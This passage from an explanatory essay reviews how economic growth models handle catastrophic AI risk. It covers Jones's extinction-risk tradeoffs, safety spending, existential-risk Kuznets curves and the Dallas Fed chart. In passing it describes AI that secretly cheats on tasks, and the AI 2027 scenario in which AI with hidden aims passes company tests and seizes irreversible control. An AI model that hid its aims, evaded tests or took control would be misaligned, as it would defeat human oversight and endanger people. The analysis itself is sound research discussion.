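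The models' results are conditional on AI working as intended, which is a reasonable assumption for many questions. Someone estimating how many office workers might need unemployment benefits in 2028 if AI did 4 percent of all work can reasonably assume that the AI mostly does its job. The assumption is also reasonable for comparing how wages respond to different speeds of capital accumulation.

The assumption that AI works for people matters much more when a scenario is read as a promise of abundance. In the extreme scenario, Anthropic writes, "the main challenge is not achieving economic growth" but sharing the benefits. This is true in the model because nothing in it could stop AI from working for people. In reality, a government can share out only the income that people still control, so keeping AI under control would have to come first. A failure to do so wouldn't show up in growth figures,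 because in the example with AI systems that reinvest everything, growth is fastest when they own nearly all the capital.

The omission does most harm when someone uses the models to rank policies, and Anthropic plans to use its model to inform the policies it proposes. Suppose a law required a person to check every task AI does, at a cost of $10 each. In the substantial scenario as published, the law would cut the gain per task from 0.45 to 0.30 and the rise in TFP from 3.2 to 2.2 percent, with no benefit, because AI in the model never cheats. But with the invented losses from the earlier example and a cheating rate of 8 percent that firms don't know about, the average task done by AI costs $122 without the law and $87 with it, compared with $100 when a person does it.

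The same problem affects any comparison that includes slower automation, tests before release or rules that keep a person able to stop a machine. The models can estimate what such policies cost but have no variable for the harm the policies might prevent.

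## What do economic models say when catastrophe is included?

A few economists have added catastrophe to growth models, usually as a probability that everyone dies. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) calculates how large a chance of extinction people should accept in return for much faster growth. The answers range from about 2 percent to more than 90 percent, depending mostly on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

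### A gamble on growth

In Jones's simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. People choose how many years to use it and, if they survive, keep the higher consumption forever.

To weigh the two, Jones needs a price for life. The values American policymakers use imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times average yearly consumption. A 1 percent risk of death therefore costs as much as losing 6 percent of consumption. AI adds 10 percent, so the first year is worth it. People should continue as long as

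yearly risk × value of a year of life ≤ growth rate

with the value of life measured in years of consumption. At a 1 percent risk, they should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

How soon that point comes depends on the utility function, which gives people's wellbeing at each level of consumption. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The parameter γ measures the function's curvature, as η does in Korinek and Suh's growth formula, and equals 1 in the logarithmic case. When γ is 2, wellbeing is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today. Each doubling then closes half of the remaining distance to a ceiling of 7.

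Both cases are easy to work by hand:

- With logarithmic utility, a year of life is worth 6 + ln c. This reaches 10 when ln c is 4, so consumption has to rise 55-fold. That takes 40 years at 10 percent, and the chance of extinction adds up to 33 percent.
- With γ at 2, a year of life is worth 7c − 1. This reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or 1.57. That takes four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 percent.

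At a yearly risk of 2 percent, the expected loss from the first year of AI is 12 percent and the gain is 10 percent, so it is best never to start, whatever the curvature of the utility function. Under logarithmic utility, raising the yearly risk from 1 to 2 percent therefore cuts the optimal time running AI from 40 years to zero. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up".

People would also disagree about how much risk to accept. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the average should accept a yearly risk of up to 4 percent for the same growth, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept less than 0.8 percent. The people who build AI and invest in it are mostly rich, so on this reasoning they should be among the more cautious.

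### What longer lives do to the answer

In Jones's second model, which is closer to the choice in takeover stories, the world takes a single gamble on AI. If it loses, everyone dies at once, and if it wins, growth rises from 2 to 10 percent a year. AI might also cut the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the largest risk of extinction worth taking.

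| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The middle row can be calculated by comparing the value of the future with and without AI. Future wellbeing counts for 2 percent less each year, half of that because of ordinary mortality, so the ceiling of 7 a year is worth 7/0.02, or 350. People fall short of the ceiling by 1/c, which shrinks by 2 percent a year as they get richer. Without AI, the shortfall is therefore worth 1/(0.02 + 0.02), or 25, and the future is worth 325. With 10 percent growth, the shortfall drops to 1/(0.02 + 0.10), or 8.3, and the future is worth 341.7. The gamble is worth taking if the chance of survival is above 325/341.7, which means a risk below 4.9 percent. Even infinite consumption would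 only remove the whole shortfall, raising the limit to 7.1 percent.

Halving mortality raises the value of the ceiling to 7/0.015, or 467. Longer lives would justify a 26 percent extinction risk even without extra growth, so they account for nearly all of the 29 percent. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units" because both change the chance of being alive.

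The result changes substantially as γ varies between 1 and 2, a range economists use. At 1.5, the same equations give a limit of about 10 percent if lives don't get longer. At 1 or below, they imply that people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing.

Giving the distant future more weight doesn't reliably lower the acceptable risk either. With a lower discount rate and γ at 2, the maximum acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7 to 3 percent if lifespans stay the same, but rises to 91 percent if they increase. Part of that rise comes from population growth, because Jones holds the birth rate constant. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan is worth a risk of up to 50 percent.

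These limits assume a choice between taking the gamble now and never taking it, and Jones notes that waiting for a lower risk may be better. Using the numbers above, suppose γ is 2, AI would halve mortality, and the risk today is 20 percent. Gambling now is better than never gambling, but spending ten years at ordinary growth first is better still if the delay brings the risk below about 17 percent. A 29 percent limit is therefore a poor argument for going ahead now. Tom Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds an option to pause, and in corrected code from August 2025, some pause is the best choice in certain cases.

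### How much should people pay to lower the risk?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will arrive anyway and asks what safety is worth. American agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person. Jones also points out that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP by reducing activity in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent.

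In the main case, Jones assumes that AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction, and that extinction would come ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Future generations are given no weight. Under these assumptions, the optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. When Jones draws the inputs at random from wide ranges, the optimal share averages 8.1 percent of GDP, and in a third of the draws it is zero.

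The March 2025 version has a problem with units that makes these shares far too high. The equations include the risk reduction from ten years of spending but only one year of the consumption people give up for it. Jones puts the value of removing all the removable risk at 60 percent of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years would cost 158 percent of one year's GDP and remove only two-thirds of that risk. Counting all ten years of lost consumption has the same effect as dividing the assumed risk by ten. The last column of the table includes this correction, and the bottom two rows apply the equations to higher risks.

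| Case | Share of GDP by Jones's equations | Share if all ten years of cost count |
|---|---|---|
| Main case, 1% risk | 15.8% | 0 |
| 0.5% risk | 8.3% | 0 |
| 2% risk | 23.2% | 0 |
| A life worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0 |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 4.9% |
| 5% risk | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% risk | 40% | 15.8% |

Large spending is still justified if the risk is high. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, though those estimates don't refer to a single decade. If the risk is 1 percent, the case for large spending depends on finding cheap measures. Spending 0.1 percent of GDP a year for ten years would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of extinction from 1 percent to 0.992 percent, which seems a low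 bar. For the United States, that would be nearly $30 billion a year. By comparison, Toby Ord estimates that the world spent only about $100 million in 2020 specifically on existential risks of all kinds.

None of this requires concern for people who don't exist yet. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. Governments may still hold back because safety is a global public good. In the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the minister and economist Andrew Leigh argues that each country hopes others will pay, and that the unborn can't vote or bargain.

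### Does faster growth raise the total risk?

Jones treats a world without advanced AI as safe from extinction. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) assume the world is already dangerous, for example because of nuclear weapons. If the yearly chance of catastrophe stays at 0.1 percent forever, catastrophe is eventually certain, and stopping technology at today's level would prevent people from ever reaching a safer one.

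State risk is danger that depends on the level of technology. Suppose civilisation has to pass through a dangerous period that lasts 100 years at normal speed, with a 0.1 percent risk each year. Its chance of surviving is 90.5 percent. At twice the speed, with the same yearly risk, the period lasts 50 years and the chance is 95.1 percent.

Growth can also help by making people willing to pay for safety. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more. Under ideal policy, the yearly risk first rises with technology and then falls, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve. Long-run survival again depends on the curvature of utility, γ. If γ is above 1, the yearly risk falls fast enough to leave some chance of surviving for good. Otherwise, catastrophe is eventually certain. In an example with γ at 1.5 and a yearly risk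 of 0.1 percent today, the probability of long-run survival is about 65 percent. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that probability by about 0.7 percentage points.

The argument weakens when the danger comes from developing something new, which is called transition risk. If each invention carries a fixed risk, inventing faster brings the danger forward without changing the total, and stopping avoids the remaining risk. If inventing faster also makes each invention more dangerous, the total rises. For instance, if doubling the speed quadruples the yearly risk, the dangerous period lasts half as long, but the total risk doubles.

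Misaligned AI looks more like this last case. In *AI 2027*, a company trains successor AIs faster than its staff can check them, so each increase in speed leaves less time for safety research per generation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic result also assumes that all technologies speed up together. They point out that it doesn't cover speeding up one dangerous technology while defences against it advance at their old pace, as a race to build AI might do.

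The models also assume a sensible planner. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of an early draft, objected that even rich countries may build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered. According to the abstract of the December 2025 version, the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may be high. This is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but it gives little support for building AI as fast as possible.

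### The Dallas Fed's chart

In June 2025, two researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published the most widely noticed chart of these possibilities, though it contains no model of them. It shows American GDP per person since 1870, with four paths to 2050. In the first, living standards keep growing at about 1.9 percent a year. In the second, AI raises annual growth by 0.3 percentage points for a decade, which makes people a few thousand dollars a year richer by 2050. In the third, machines end scarcity and GDP per person rises steeply. In the fourth, it falls to zero because machines cause human extinction.

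Wynne and Derr, whose article *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* contains the chart, label the two extreme lines hypothetical and see little evidence for putting much weight on either. They prefer the second path, which uses the low end of a range of estimates from Goldman Sachs. In *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, Richey complains that neither extreme line comes from a model, a regression or even a spreadsheet. Richey is right, so the chart is not evidence of how likely either extreme is. It does show that researchers at a central bank considered extinction worth including alongside an ordinary projection.

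The fourth line also assumes that production stops if humans die out. In *AI 2027*, the robot economy keeps growing after the AI has killed nearly everyone. GDP per person would then tend towards infinity as the population shrank, and the benign and deadly lines would look alike until the population reached zero and GDP per person became undefined.

### A price without an explanation

Jones's models and the growth models that followed can be used to calculate how much avoiding a given risk is worth, but not to estimate the risk from misaligned AI, because the modeller supplies that number. In Jones's 2025 paper, spending can lower the risk, but how much each dollar lowers it is also an assumption. A single number also covers different dangers. Jones's slides from August 2025 distinguish people who misuse AI, say to design a virus, from a superintelligence that is itself dangerous. Laboratory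 security might help with the first and do nothing about the second, yet the model can't be used to rank spending on one against spending on the other.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, go further than most by naming ways AI could end badly and letting the risk vary with consumption. For some values of their model's inputs, people would prefer never to develop transformative AI. But the economy's consumption is a remote cause of misalignment. For example, two companies could sell equally useful AI even though only one had tested it for hidden aims.

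Takeover stories are better than economic models at explaining how a catastrophe could happen. *AI 2027* describes how the AI acquires its aims, why the company's tests miss them, and why a committee keeps using the AI after a warning. But it doesn't estimate what people would lose by waiting or how much safety is worth at each step.

One could combine the two by breaking Jones's single number into steps. Using invented figures, suppose an AI system has a 40 percent chance of having dangerous aims, tests miss half of dangerous systems, and a dangerous system that passes has a 25 percent chance of gaining irreversible control. The risk is then 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 5 percent, just above Jones's limit of 4.9 percent when γ is 2 and AI does not lengthen lives. If better tests missed only a quarter of dangerous systems, the risk would fall to 2.5 percent and the gamble would be worth taking. Researchers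 can investigate each step separately, although the last is very hard to measure safely. The steps may also depend on one another, since a system good enough to take control is probably also better at passing tests.

### Why few economists model superhuman AI

Disbelief in very powerful AI is one reason so little of this work exists. The organisers of the September 2025 NBER conference had to ask contributors to assume it, which suggests that many would not have done so unprompted. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) admits to having worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what would happen if computers could do everything people can.

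Jakub Growiec, who co-wrote *The Economics of p(doom)*, finds that other economists tend to assume, without saying so, that AI will always be a tool that people control. Growiec also describes publishing academic papers on transformative AI as "a nightmare". That would especially discourage younger economists, who need publications to get jobs.

The discipline's methods also play a part. Leigh points out in a lecture that economists mostly study small changes and shocks that an economy recovers from, and are less comfortable with an event that has no recovery and no agreed probability. Such an event is hard to estimate from past data because no economy has been through it.

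A blunter explanation is the title of an online essay, *four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future ai*. One reply defends economists by arguing that most academics doubt superintelligence will arrive within a decade, and that scepticism about grandiose claims usually serves economists well. This is a fair defence of their timelines but a weaker defence of leaving the possibility out of their models, because a risk can be worth modelling even at a probability of 14 percent, the chance that economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave to rapid AI progress.

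Economists are neglecting catastrophic risk less than they used to. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) lists safety risks among nine grand challenges for the field, and Jones's spending paper became a chapter of the NBER volume.
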